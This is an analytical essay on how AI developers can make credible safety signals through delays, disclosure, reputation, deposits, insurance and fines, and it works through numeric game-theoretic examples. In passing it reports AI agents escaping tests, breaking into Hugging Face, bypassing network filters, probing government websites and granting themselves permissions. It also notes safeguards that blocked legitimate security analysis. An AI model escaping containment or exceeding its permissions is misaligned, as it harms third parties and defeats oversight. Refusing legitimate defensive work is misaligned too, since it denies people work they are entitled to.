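The best reason to expect a delay to cost a careful developer less than a careless one is that the careful developer can use the time to run tests and fix problems, which it wanted to do anyway. But other things also affect the cost. A company whose model isn't ready loses nothing by "holding it back", a rich company can wait more easily than a poor one, and a company with a mediocre product gives up fewer sales than the market leader. Outsiders may therefore learn from a delay which companies are rich or behind schedule, but very little about which are careful.

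Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, studies how states convince each other that their goals are compatible. He points out that a credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not cost an honest one anything. Outsiders judging a developer's sacrifice therefore have to estimate what it would have cost a careless company in the same position, rather than rely only on what it cost the developer.

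Yoder also explains why honest parties often fail to signal their intentions. Gestures of goodwill between states tend to leave the sender more vulnerable, so even well-meaning states hesitate to make them, which makes them hard to distinguish from hostile states. Careful AI developers face a similar problem if they expect a careless rival to overtake them during a delay, so a developer's failure to delay doesn't prove that it is careless.

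### Four ways to pay

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They used four kinds of signal that the political scientist Kai Quek had set out in 2021. The kinds differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

| Kind | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example in AI |
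|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Continuing to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | It can recover some of the cost | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

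Investment in interpretable models belongs in the last row only if a careful developer recovers more of the money than a careless one. That seems plausible, since a developer that looks for faults inside its models can avoid some expensive failures, while one that never looks has wasted the money.

The brief defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. That definition fits tying hands well, but it fits sunk costs less well, because a developer that has built a testing laboratory has spent the money whether or not it later heeds the tests. Outsiders can learn something about a developer's character from sunk and installment costs. Tying hands and reducible costs can also change what the developer will later want to do, so they may work even on a careless one.

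### Anthropic's delayed release of Claude

In the brief's case study on AI companies, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner argued that Anthropic sent a costly signal by holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. In their view, giving up possible revenue showed that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost.

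They were less impressed by OpenAI's signal, the system card published with GPT-4, which described the model's risks and how OpenAI had tested for them. Researchers liked the card, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier, and rivals had responded by speeding up or bypassing their own safety reviews. Google created a "green lane" to release products faster. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a modest research preview, but outsiders learned more from its effects than from the system card.

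It is hard to know how much the Claude delay proves about intentions, because nobody can say what an earlier release would have earned and therefore what the delay cost. Some commentators have guessed that people at OpenAI already knew what Claude could do. If so, the delay may have done little to prevent a race, though it may have been no less sincere.

Anthropic's later conduct is a more serious problem for this reading. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. It later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Much of the evidence for the original impression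 comes from private conversations, so it is difficult to say what Anthropic had promised. The revenue it lost on the first Claude may have shown what it wanted at the time, but that revenue was already gone, so the loss did not make racing more expensive later.

Caution can also be good advertising. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, an article on the institute's website, that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. If so, the delay cost Anthropic less than it appeared to. Spence's condition allows a careful company to profit from its signal, so the delay can still be a credible signal unless a careless company could have collected the same reward.

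Toner was on OpenAI's board when the brief came out. According to New York Times reporting relayed by Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded her in an email and said the paper put the company at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. Although one could doubt a board member's neutrality about her company's rival, her judgment is more believable by the brief's own logic because it got her into trouble, and praising OpenAI would have been much safer.

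### When a hostile party has more to gain from trust

In the cases so far, the careless developer wants trust about as much as the careful one does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a case in which the more dangerous party wants it far more. State A, which stands for the United States, is about to develop AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of another state, B. B may start a preventive war to stop it, and A wants to convince B that it will hold back.

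The game has three stages:

- A learns whether it is restrained or aggressive, which B cannot see, and chooses a signal of size *m*.
- B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, the game ends.
- If B has not attacked, A obtains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose each side loses 30 in a war. If A exploits its advantage, B loses 200, while A gains 100 if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. Peace is worth 0 to both. Patell and Guest leave these values as letters, but numbers make each signal's effect easier to see. The entries below are the payoffs of an aggressive A.

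| Signal | B attacks | A exploits its advantage | A holds back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −30 | 100 − *m* | 0 | Both types hold back if *m* is at least 100 |
| Sunk costs | −30 − *m* | 100 − *m* | −*m* | B learns nothing |
| Installment costs | −30 | 100 − *m* | −*m* | B learns nothing |
| Reducible costs | −30 − *m* | 100 − *m* | 0 | Both types hold back if *m* is at least 100 |

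With sunk costs, an aggressive A always copies a restrained one. Avoiding war saves either type 30, but it also gives an aggressive A the chance to gain 100. The signal would have to cost at least 130 to deter the aggressive type, but a restrained A would rather fight than bear a cost above 30. No sunk cost can therefore separate the two types, as was the case with the careless developer that valued trust at 300. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

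Tying hands can work because A pays only if it exploits its advantage. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive A prefers to hold back, so B has no reason to attack. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium because both types behave alike. B still cannot tell which type it faces, but it no longer needs to. Reducible costs have the same effect, except that A pays at the start, for instance into an escrow account, and gets the money back by behaving well.

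Patell and Guest find one case in which the types separate. They suppose that an aggressive A dreads leaving its advantage unused, because B may catch up. If this dread lowers A's payoff by at least 30 and the penalty for breaking its word is at least 130, A would rather fight at once than pretend to be restrained. Reducible costs can separate the types in a similar way. An aggressor with this dread is rather unusual, however, and more generally a large enough penalty can restrain A without revealing anything about it.

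The game may make reassurance harder than it is in reality, because it assumes B is sure that A will get a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest themselves doubt that such an advantage is possible. If B thinks A is equally likely to be restrained or aggressive, and nothing would hold an aggressive A back, then B expects to lose 100 by waiting and only 30 by attacking. If B also thinks A has only a one-in-five chance of getting the advantage, the expected loss from waiting falls to 20 and B leaves A alone. With that much uncertainty, even a weak signal could change B's decision.

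### When power or character changes

Patell and Guest give two reasons why a signal that works today may fail later. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a state that depends on others has reasons to behave well, but those reasons may weaken once it has overwhelming power. The second is that penalties that look enormous now could become trivial if AI makes the state much richer. In the example, a penalty of 100 restrains A only as long as dominance is worth no more than 100 to it. If dominance turns out to be worth 1,000, A will accept the penalty and pursue dominance anyway.

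Reputation is an especially weak constraint on a state that no longer needs its partners, since it has less to fear from their disapproval. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Yoder finds the same problem with rising powers in general, because a hostile state has good reason to cooperate until others can no longer constrain it. A developer with a small lead needs customers and regulators to think well of it, so its good behaviour then is weaker evidence of what it would do with a very large lead.

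The type shift problem is that a party's character may change. Governments change hands, and people who have never held great power may want different things once they do. Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained A turns aggressive with probability *p* before gaining its advantage. B then expects to lose 200*p* by waiting and 30 by attacking, so it attacks if *p* is above 15%, even if B is certain that A is restrained today.

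That calculation assumes that a newly aggressive A would exploit its advantage. If the penalty were already at least 100, it would deter A, so a change of character would do no harm unless it also raised the value A put on dominance. The problem therefore mainly affects signals that persuade B of A's good character. A company's character can also change when it gets a new chief executive or its investors become impatient, and a sacrifice made by the old leadership is weak evidence of the new leadership's intentions.

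Signals that a party keeps renewing give more up-to-date evidence of its intentions, which is one reason Patell and Guest see some value in continuing diplomacy even though promises are easy to make. They also consider "foreclosure guarantees," which make the harmful act impossible. One example is AI systems that reliably refuse to help attack other countries. Such guarantees would survive a change of leadership. But nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and the other side would have to be confident that no secret system existed without the restriction.

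### When silence is bad news

Showing its test results may demand less of a careful developer than making a sacrifice. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed why a party that can prove the truth should end up revealing it even when it is unflattering.

Suppose every developer has a safety score, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, which it can publish or hide but not falsify. If everyone hid their scores, outsiders would assume an average of 50, so developers with scores above 50 would publish them. The remaining developers would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and the average would fall again. This would continue until outsiders took silence to mean a score of 0, by which point every developer with a higher score would have published it without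 a regulator requiring it.

In practice, developers withhold a lot of information, and a small change to the example shows why. Suppose a developer loses the equivalent of 10 points by publishing, perhaps because it gives away trade secrets. Developers with scores below 20 then stay silent. Their average score is 10, which is also what a developer with a score of 20 would have left after that loss.

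Silence is even safer for a developer if outsiders don't know who has run the test. Suppose half of all developers have never run it, and the rest can publish their scores for free. Every developer with a score below about 41 can then hide among the untested ones. This also gives developers a reason not to test, since a developer that has never measured a danger has no result to conceal.

People may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory version of the game in which senders withheld unfavourable results and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback. A developer has little reason to publish a bad report if it expects the public to ignore a missing one.

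The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on what good news is. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because it was so capable at hacking. The results in the card could alarm a worried citizen but persuade an investor that Anthropic was ahead. Developers of harmless and dangerous models alike may have reasons to publish or to stay silent, depending on whom they want to impress. Publishing details of a dangerous ability can also help attackers, so a careful developer will sometimes stay silent.

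### How easily a signal can be faked

A signal's cost is separate from its fakeability, which *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) defines as how difficult it is to send a signal successfully without performing the action that goes with it. A developer could publicly burn a billion dollars, and this would be expensive and impossible to fake but prove little about its safety work. A test that outsiders can repeat might cost almost nothing and prove much more about that work.

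A developer can fake a delay fairly easily by announcing that it is holding back a model that was never ready. A safety report is also easy to fake if outsiders judge it by its length and tone, and AI has greatly reduced the work of writing one. In experiments on hiring and startup investing, giving applicants ChatGPT made employers and investors 4 to 9% less accurate at judging them. It helped in some cases, including with applicants from countries where English is not the main language.

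Rosenstock treats a signal's meaning as something that develops through use. In her simplest model, a sender sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails and sends one of two messages to a receiver who cannot see the coin. Neither message means anything at first. If both people benefit when the receiver guesses correctly, they will eventually settle on a code, either by trial and error or because people who communicate badly drop out.

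Careless developers, however, benefit when the receiver guesses wrong. If independent audits start to impress customers, careless developers have a reason to look for lenient auditors, and the more of them do so, the less informative audits become. Rosenstock therefore treats resistance to this kind of gaming as part of designing a signal. She also identifies a trade-off between cheap signals, which companies can send without changing how they behave, and expensive ones, which may leave a company unable to survive the competition.

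### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI repeatedly stopped work it would ordinarily have wanted to continue. By its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and held back its largest planned run until August 28. It announced the pause on August 18. In late September it halted other training of its most capable models, as well as evaluations and some uses of those models with tools. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) then relayed the news that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

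The August pause was short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI lost some training time, but it could presumably use the idle chips for other work. Only its staff, and perhaps the firms that supply its computing power, could have seen which runs had stopped, so everyone else had to take OpenAI's word for it. In the example with monthly costs of 10 and 25, a two-week pause would cost a careless developer 12.5, which it would accept for a reward of 100.

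The pause in late September was broader and had no end date, so it could have become far more expensive. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which left the decision to OpenAI. Reports differed about the cause. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced it to an agent that had got past a network filter on September 20 and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Yoder argues that an act is less reassuring when observers don't know which issue lies behind it. That applies here, since a company that stops because its agents are annoying the government may be showing a different kind of care from one that stops because it cannot contain them.

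Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost the most in lost business. It was also easier to observe, since customers could see that they had no new model from OpenAI, while Anthropic had just launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google was announcing Gemini 4 Argon. But nobody outside OpenAI could say how much the model would have earned, and the company's existing products were selling well. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion on September 29. The Business Times had reported more than $40 billion in August, though the two figures may be based on different measures.

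Companies also have good commercial reasons not to sell an agent that exceeds its authority, because customers will not want to let it into their systems. Other motives could explain all of the pauses. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and harsher regulation. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating leading AI companies, including OpenAI, and Axios reported that the investigation had been under way for weeks. OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from investors, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed. The fundraising could have made it keen to look responsible, or reluctant to admit that a new model had failed its tests. The pauses are also consistent with the calls for a joint slowdown, since a company that has already stopped can more easily ask its rivals to stop.

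A careless company in OpenAI's position would have had many of the same reasons to pause, though this doesn't mean that OpenAI was insincere. Suppose that after such incidents a careful company would pause 95% of the time and a careless one 80%. Someone who initially thought OpenAI was equally likely to be careful or careless should then raise the probability that it is careful from 50% to only about 54%. If OpenAI had carried on as usual, the same person should have lowered it to 20%. A longer pause with no incident behind it would be much better evidence of care, especially if an embedded evaluator could confirm what had stopped.

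## Putting enough at stake: reputation, deposits and fines

Outsiders don't need to know whether a developer is careful if it would lose more by breaking its promise than by keeping it. In the example of the pause promised in January, the developer stood to lose 50 by pausing in June and only 20 by carrying on, so it needed at least another 30 at stake. It could stake its reputation, a deposit or its executives' pay, or the law could make it liable for damages or a fine.

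### How much a reputation can secure

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that the profit a firm expects to make from its customers in future can keep it honest, even if no court enforces its promises, its managers don't value honesty for its own sake, and customers can punish it only by taking their business elsewhere.

Suppose a trusted developer makes a profit of *π* every year, and could gain *g* once by secretly skipping a safety test. With probability *p*, outsiders discover the breach and trace it to the developer, which then never makes a profit again. The developer values next year's profit at a fraction *δ* of the same profit today, the following year's at *δ*², and so on. The future profit it would lose is therefore worth

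*δπ* + *δ*²*π* + *δ*³*π* + … = *δπ*/(1 − *δ*).

This is its reputational bond. Since it might get away with cheating, it keeps its promise only if

*pδπ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *g*.

With a yearly profit of 10 and a 50% chance of discovery, the bond is worth 90 when *δ* is 0.9 and deters cheating that gains up to 45. When *δ* is 0.5, the bond is worth 10 and deters cheating only if it gains 5 or less.

Klein and Leffler showed that reputation may not keep firms honest even if customers share everything they know. If competition pushes prices down to cost, honest firms make no profit, so they have nothing to lose and will cheat. Customers who want honesty therefore have to pay more than the product costs to make. If skipping safety work gains the developer 30, with *p* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.9 as before, its profit must be at least 6.7 a year to keep it honest. If discovery were certain, 3.3 would be enough,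 so customers pay less for honesty when cheats are easier to catch.

Price competition can therefore weaken safety promises even if nobody's attitude to safety changes. According to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*, Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed that they use Chinese open-weight models for some of their regular work. Anyone can download and run these models, and they cost 60 to 90% less to run than American ones. If American developers cut their prices to compete, they will have less profit to lose.

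Klein and Leffler argued that when large profits attract new firms, the firms compete by spending on things that would be worthless if customers left, such as brand advertising, rather than by cutting prices. These assets work as collateral. A data centre works less well because a disgraced developer could rent it to somebody else.

### A developer that expects to win soon

The value of *δ* depends on both the developer's impatience and how long it expects to need other people's trust. Suppose impatience alone would put *δ* at 0.9, but the developer sees a 45% chance each year of gaining a lead so large that customers would have nowhere else to go. After that, getting caught would not hurt it. Its effective *δ* is then 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.5, and the largest gain from cheating that the threat to its reputation can deter falls from 45 to about 5.

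The same thing happens if the developer expects to take the lead on a definite date. With three years to go, it risks losing only three years' profit, worth 24.4 today, which deters gains of up to 12.2. With one year to go, the threat deters gains of up to 4.5, and after that it deters none. The gain from cheating probably rises over the same period, since a few weeks saved on testing matter most when the race is nearly over. Reputation therefore deters least when a developer is closest to having the power that worries people, which is Patell and Guest's power shift problem applied to a company.

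A company that wrongly believes it will win next year sees as little reason to protect its reputation as one that believes so correctly. Outsiders can estimate a company's revenue, but they can't easily tell how soon its leaders expect to stop needing customers' goodwill.

### Do customers, investors and staff leave?

The formula also assumes that discovery ends all future profit. Klein and Leffler assumed that every customer learns of the cheating by the next purchase and never forgets it, and that the cheater cannot re-enter the industry under a new name. They acknowledged that forgetful or newly arrived customers would make cheating more profitable.

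OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a very public test of this assumption. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's models had escaped from an internal test and that its employees didn't know for several days. Later that month, Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to build open tools for cyber defence. OpenAI wasn't a member, but Straight Arrow noted that Anthropic and Google weren't either, so OpenAI's absence may not have been a punishment. OpenAI and many companies in the alliance also signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models.

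Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model to analyse the attack because the leading American models were too cautious and their safeguards blocked the work. Reports of OpenAI's revenue in August and September give no sign that customers left in large numbers, but they can't show how much OpenAI would have earned without the break-in. Customers may also have treated the break-in as an accident rather than a broken promise.

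Investors do not seem to have been deterred either. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* says Anthropic's share offering reportedly attracted orders for about six times the number of shares available. Its filing had disclosed that models had got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions they were not supposed to have. Investors may have valued the candour, or decided that every developer had the same problem.

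Employees could do a lot of damage to an AI company by leaving, because much of its value lies in what they know and California does not enforce non-compete clauses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites the more than 700 OpenAI employees who threatened to resign in 2023. The threat was powerful, but they made it to get their chief executive back after the board removed him, so it is not evidence that staff will punish a safety failure.

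Companies acknowledge that AI puts their reputations at risk. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures, includes an annual report from January 2024 that warns investors about reputational harm and liability from AI. Such a warning is weak evidence of how much a company expects to lose, because lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable risk. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a review of AI incidents, lists fines, compensation, lost market share and legal costs among the consequences for companies. Sometimes a customer pays instead, as when a Californian law firm had to pay $31,000 for filing a brief with false citations generated by AI.

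Many harms cost the developer no money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. It gives the example of intimate images made with AI without the consent of the person shown, who may not be a customer the company could lose.

Reputation deters much less when the punishment is partial. If discovery costs the developer only a tenth of its future profit, then even with *δ* = 0.9 its reputation deters gains only up to 4.5, slightly less than when *δ* was 0.5 and discovery cost it all of that profit.

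### When the press does the checking

Publicity has changed what technology companies do. In May 2024 Google altered its AI search summaries after one recommended putting glue on pizza, and after the news site Vox exposed contract terms that stopped departing OpenAI staff from criticising the company, OpenAI dropped them. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) cites both cases and models when media coverage alone could make developers choose safety.

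Developers in the model make either safe or unsafe products. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow one of two media outlets. The good outlet investigates and charges for it, while the bad one is free and guesses at random. As in Alalawi and colleagues' model, people copy whoever is doing better.

In one of the cases they ran, adoption is worth 0.4 to a developer and making the product safe costs 0.2. If all users follow a good outlet that is right nine times in ten, a safe developer earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16 on average, and an unsafe one earns 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Safety pays. If the outlet is right only seven times in ten, the safe developer earns 0.08 and the unsafe one 0.12. In general, with accuracy *q*, adoption worth *b* and safety costing *c*, safety pays only if

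(2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*.

Once nearly every product is safe, paying for advice leaves a user worse off. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and pays 0.05 for the good outlet's advice. Adopting everything therefore yields almost 0.4, while following the advice yields about 0.31, because of the fee and because the outlet sometimes warns against a safe product. Users stop paying, developers learn that nobody is checking, and unsafe products return until users want advice again.

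Sometimes the population never recovers. When half the developers were safe at the start, the model went through these cycles indefinitely, but when only 45% were safe, it collapsed until every product was unsafe and nobody adopted any. The researchers tried more than a million starting mixtures, using somewhat different costs, and 38.6% of them collapsed in this way. In simulations where people occasionally tried a new strategy at random, the population could recover from the collapse.

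The model assumes that news outlets make honest mistakes, with no bias for or against AI. It also counts only harm to users, which they have an obvious reason to avoid, and not harm to anyone else. If a newspaper accurately reported that a popular AI system had helped somebody design a weapon, people might still use that system to write emails.

### Who pays when a model misbehaves

Developers often sell their models to businesses that deal with the public. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain with one AI provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the provider's model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider benefits from safety only because the agencies will pay more for a safer model.

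The agencies have good reason to invest in safety, since fewer accidents mean lower costs, which let a safer agency take business from its rivals. They generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because part of each agency's gain is its rivals' loss. The provider may spend too little, because it negotiates a fee with each agency separately and receives only part of the benefit its work would bring them. The agencies might be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but they cannot arrange this through separate negotiations.

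Fines for accidents increase safety spending in Tsoy's model, though with diminishing returns. If doubling safety training data halves the rate of avoidable accidents, the amount a travel agency collects rises with the square root of the penalty, so a regulator would have to quadruple the penalty to double the data. Minimum standards never reduce safety in the model, but very strict ones could make the agencies stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies increase both safety and profits, but taxpayers pay for them.

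Most companies that publish safety frameworks are in the provider's position, so the model suggests that their business customers would not press them hard enough on safety. Tsoy probably exaggerates the problem by assuming that accidents do not directly damage the provider's reputation. But the model covers ordinary errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes, for which market pressure is likely to be even weaker.

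### Deposits and escrow

A developer can also hand over money in advance and forfeit it if it breaks its promise. It doesn't matter then whether customers notice or care. With a deposit of *D*, the developer keeps its promise if

*p*(*D* + *δπ*/(1 − *δ*)) ≥ *g*.

The developer with *δ* = 0.5 had a reputational bond of only 10. To deter a gain of 45 when the chance of discovery is 50%, the total at stake must be 90, so the deposit must make up the other 80. In the January example, where everyone can see what happens in June, a deposit of a little over 30 would be enough.

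An honest developer gets the deposit back but can't use the money in the meantime. If its investors expect a return of 15% and the deposit earns 5%, a deposit of 80 costs it 8 a year, most of its annual profit of 10. Somebody also has to decide whether a breach occurred, and that person should not be the developer or anyone who would keep the forfeited money.

In an escrow arrangement, an independent third party holds the deposit. Patell and Guest identify several problems with using escrow to guarantee a state's restraint that also apply to companies.

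One problem with deposits is deciding when to return the money. If the date is fixed, the depositor can keep its promise until then, collect the money and break the promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the owner can keep using, such as AI chips housed in another country. The owner could use the chips remotely and indefinitely, but the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Another option is to hold the deposit until some time after AI reaches an agreed level, which would at least give everyone else time to prepare.

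The amount is also hard to set. A deposit large enough to deter a breach may be more than anyone will agree to, and economic growth driven by AI could make it trivial later. In the example, if the gain from cheating doubles from 45 to 90, the deposit has to rise from 80 to 170. The deposit could grow with the depositor's economy, or it could consist of things that AI will not make more plentiful, such as the prized historical artefacts that Patell and Guest mention.

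A depositor that becomes powerful enough may take the deposit back by force. If the holder can destroy the deposit at the first sign of a breach, an aggressive state has to attack its victim and the holder at the same time, which is harder. A company is unlikely to use force, but it could tie up the deposit in court or persuade a friendly government to release it.

### Liability when the damage exceeds the company

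The law already puts a company's assets at stake by making it pay for some of the harm it causes. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and lawyers call it judgment-proof when the damages would exceed its assets. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and $500 million of safety work would remove the danger. The work is worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of $1 billion. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $200 million, and it has no financial reason to do the work.

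Trout considered which AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that he thinks a company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors, who could decide to leave instead. He used figures from 2025, when OpenAI projected annual revenue of $13 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown a great deal since. But the potential damage may also be larger than $20 billion. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) relays an estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance start-up, produced the estimate with co-authors who included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some people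 in the insurance industry consider AIUC's warnings overblown and a way of selling new policies.

Many AI companies own little that a court could sell to compensate victims. Much of their value lies in their brands, their algorithms and the knowledge of staff who can leave. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, a brand is good collateral for a promise because it becomes worthless when the firm is disgraced. But victims can then recover little from the brand, so a claim on a data centre would be more useful to them.

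Liability also has to apply to the right conduct. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) found that American lawsuits over AI were concentrated on intellectual property. Developers may therefore be learning to be careful about copyright sooner than about the dangers their safety frameworks are meant to address.

### Insurance

Insurance could solve the problem of limited assets, since the insurer pays what the developer cannot. But it may make the developer less careful, because somebody else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. The insurer can inspect the developer, make safety measures a condition of cover, leave part of the loss with the developer, and charge careless clients more.

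An insurer can punish carelessness before any accident happens by charging a higher premium. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss, and a careless one has a 5% chance. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, the fair premiums are $200 million and $1 billion, so a developer the insurer finds careless would pay $800 million more each year. If the insurer cannot tell the two apart and there are equal numbers of each, it has to charge both $600 million. Being careful then does not lower a developer's premium, and careful developers may stop buying insurance, much as owners of good cars leave the used-car market in Akerlof's model.

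Much AI insurance resembles that second case. According to AIUC, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from conventional policies that do not mention it, so the risk is largely unpriced. Insurers have begun to refuse cover for it. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes standard clauses, available since January 2026, that exclude harm arising from generative AI in general liability policies. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions in insurers' filings across 49 states by mid-2026. An exclusion returns the risk to the policyholder, which gives it a reason to take care again, but only up to the value of its own assets.

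Developers can buy little insurance relative to their potential liabilities. In October 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and that it and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to pay large claims. A year later, Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported that the reinsurer Munich Re offered up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Insurers specialising in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic warned in its share-offering filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that a catastrophe could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, could cover.

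Even a small insurance policy can be useful evidence, because an outside company has examined the risk and stands to lose its own money if its judgment is wrong. Hindustan Times notes that insurers often test AI systems before covering them, which amounts to an audit. A developer that pays claims from its investors' money still has something at stake, but nobody independent has examined the risk.

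Trout proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters and have a reason to insist on proper inspections. He would not let a developer satisfy the rule by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for AIUC, although he says it did not fund the research. He acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business or encouraged clients to meet requirements only superficially and hide information. A mutual owned by a handful of AI companies might also be too lenient with all of them.

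### Putting executives' own pay at risk

A penalty that would ruin a company may barely affect the person who decides to skip a test. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of her company and will receive a $2 million bonus if it releases a model on time. If rushing the tests carries an even chance of a $1 billion fine, the company's expected loss is $500 million, but her share is only $500,000, so she still has a financial reason to rush.

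The company could hold back $5 million of her pay for several years and cancel it if a breach comes to light. Her expected loss would then be $3 million, so she would do better to wait. The company has to hold the money for longer than breaches usually take to come to light, and it shouldn't pay her in shares, which could rise sharply if the rushed model succeeds. The arrangement also gives her a reason to hide evidence, so it works best when someone outside her control can find it.

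### Why a fine can be too large

Larger penalties do not always work better. Any system of enforcement sometimes punishes the innocent, so the threat of ruin can keep honest developers out of a voluntary scheme. A self-described non-specialist illustrated this problem with a small model on an online forum in 2026.

Let *V* be what a developer gains from belonging to the scheme, for example through access to a market, and *C* the cost of following its rules. Secretly breaking them saves that cost and brings a further gain *G*, but hiding the breach costs *H*. A cheat has to pay the fine *F* with probability *p*₁, and an honest member has to pay it by mistake with probability *p*₂. The developer's expected payoffs are

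- following the rules: *V* − *C* − *p*₂*F*
- cheating: *V* + *G* − *H* − *p*₁*F*
- staying out: 0.

Following the rules beats cheating if the fine is above a lower bound,

*F* > (*G* + *C* − *H*)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂),

and it beats staying out if the fine is below an upper bound,

*F* < (*V* − *C*)/*p*₂.

The forum post sets *V* at 0.48, *C* at 0.20, *G* at 0.35 and *H* at 0.10, in units such as billions of euros. Cheats have to pay the fine half the time and honest members 6% of the time. The fine must be more than 1.02 (0.45/0.44) and less than 4.67 (0.28/0.06). With a fine of 1.46, a developer that follows the rules is 0.19 better off than if it had cheated or stayed out.

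These figures are invented, but changing them one at a time shows what can make the scheme fail.

| Change | Fine must be above | Fine must be below | Is there a fine that works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 4.67 | Yes |
| Cheats pay 25% of the time | 2.37 | 4.67 | Yes, but a larger one |
| Honest members pay 25% of the time | 1.80 | 1.12 | No |
| Membership is worth 0.24 | 1.02 | 0.67 | No |

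If the other figures keep their original values, no fine works once honest members have to pay more than about 19% of the time, because a fine large enough to stop cheating would also drive them away. The last row could describe a scheme that few developers have joined, since the post assumes that membership is worth more when the scheme covers more of the industry. A new scheme may therefore have to offer benefits of its own before its fines can deter cheating.

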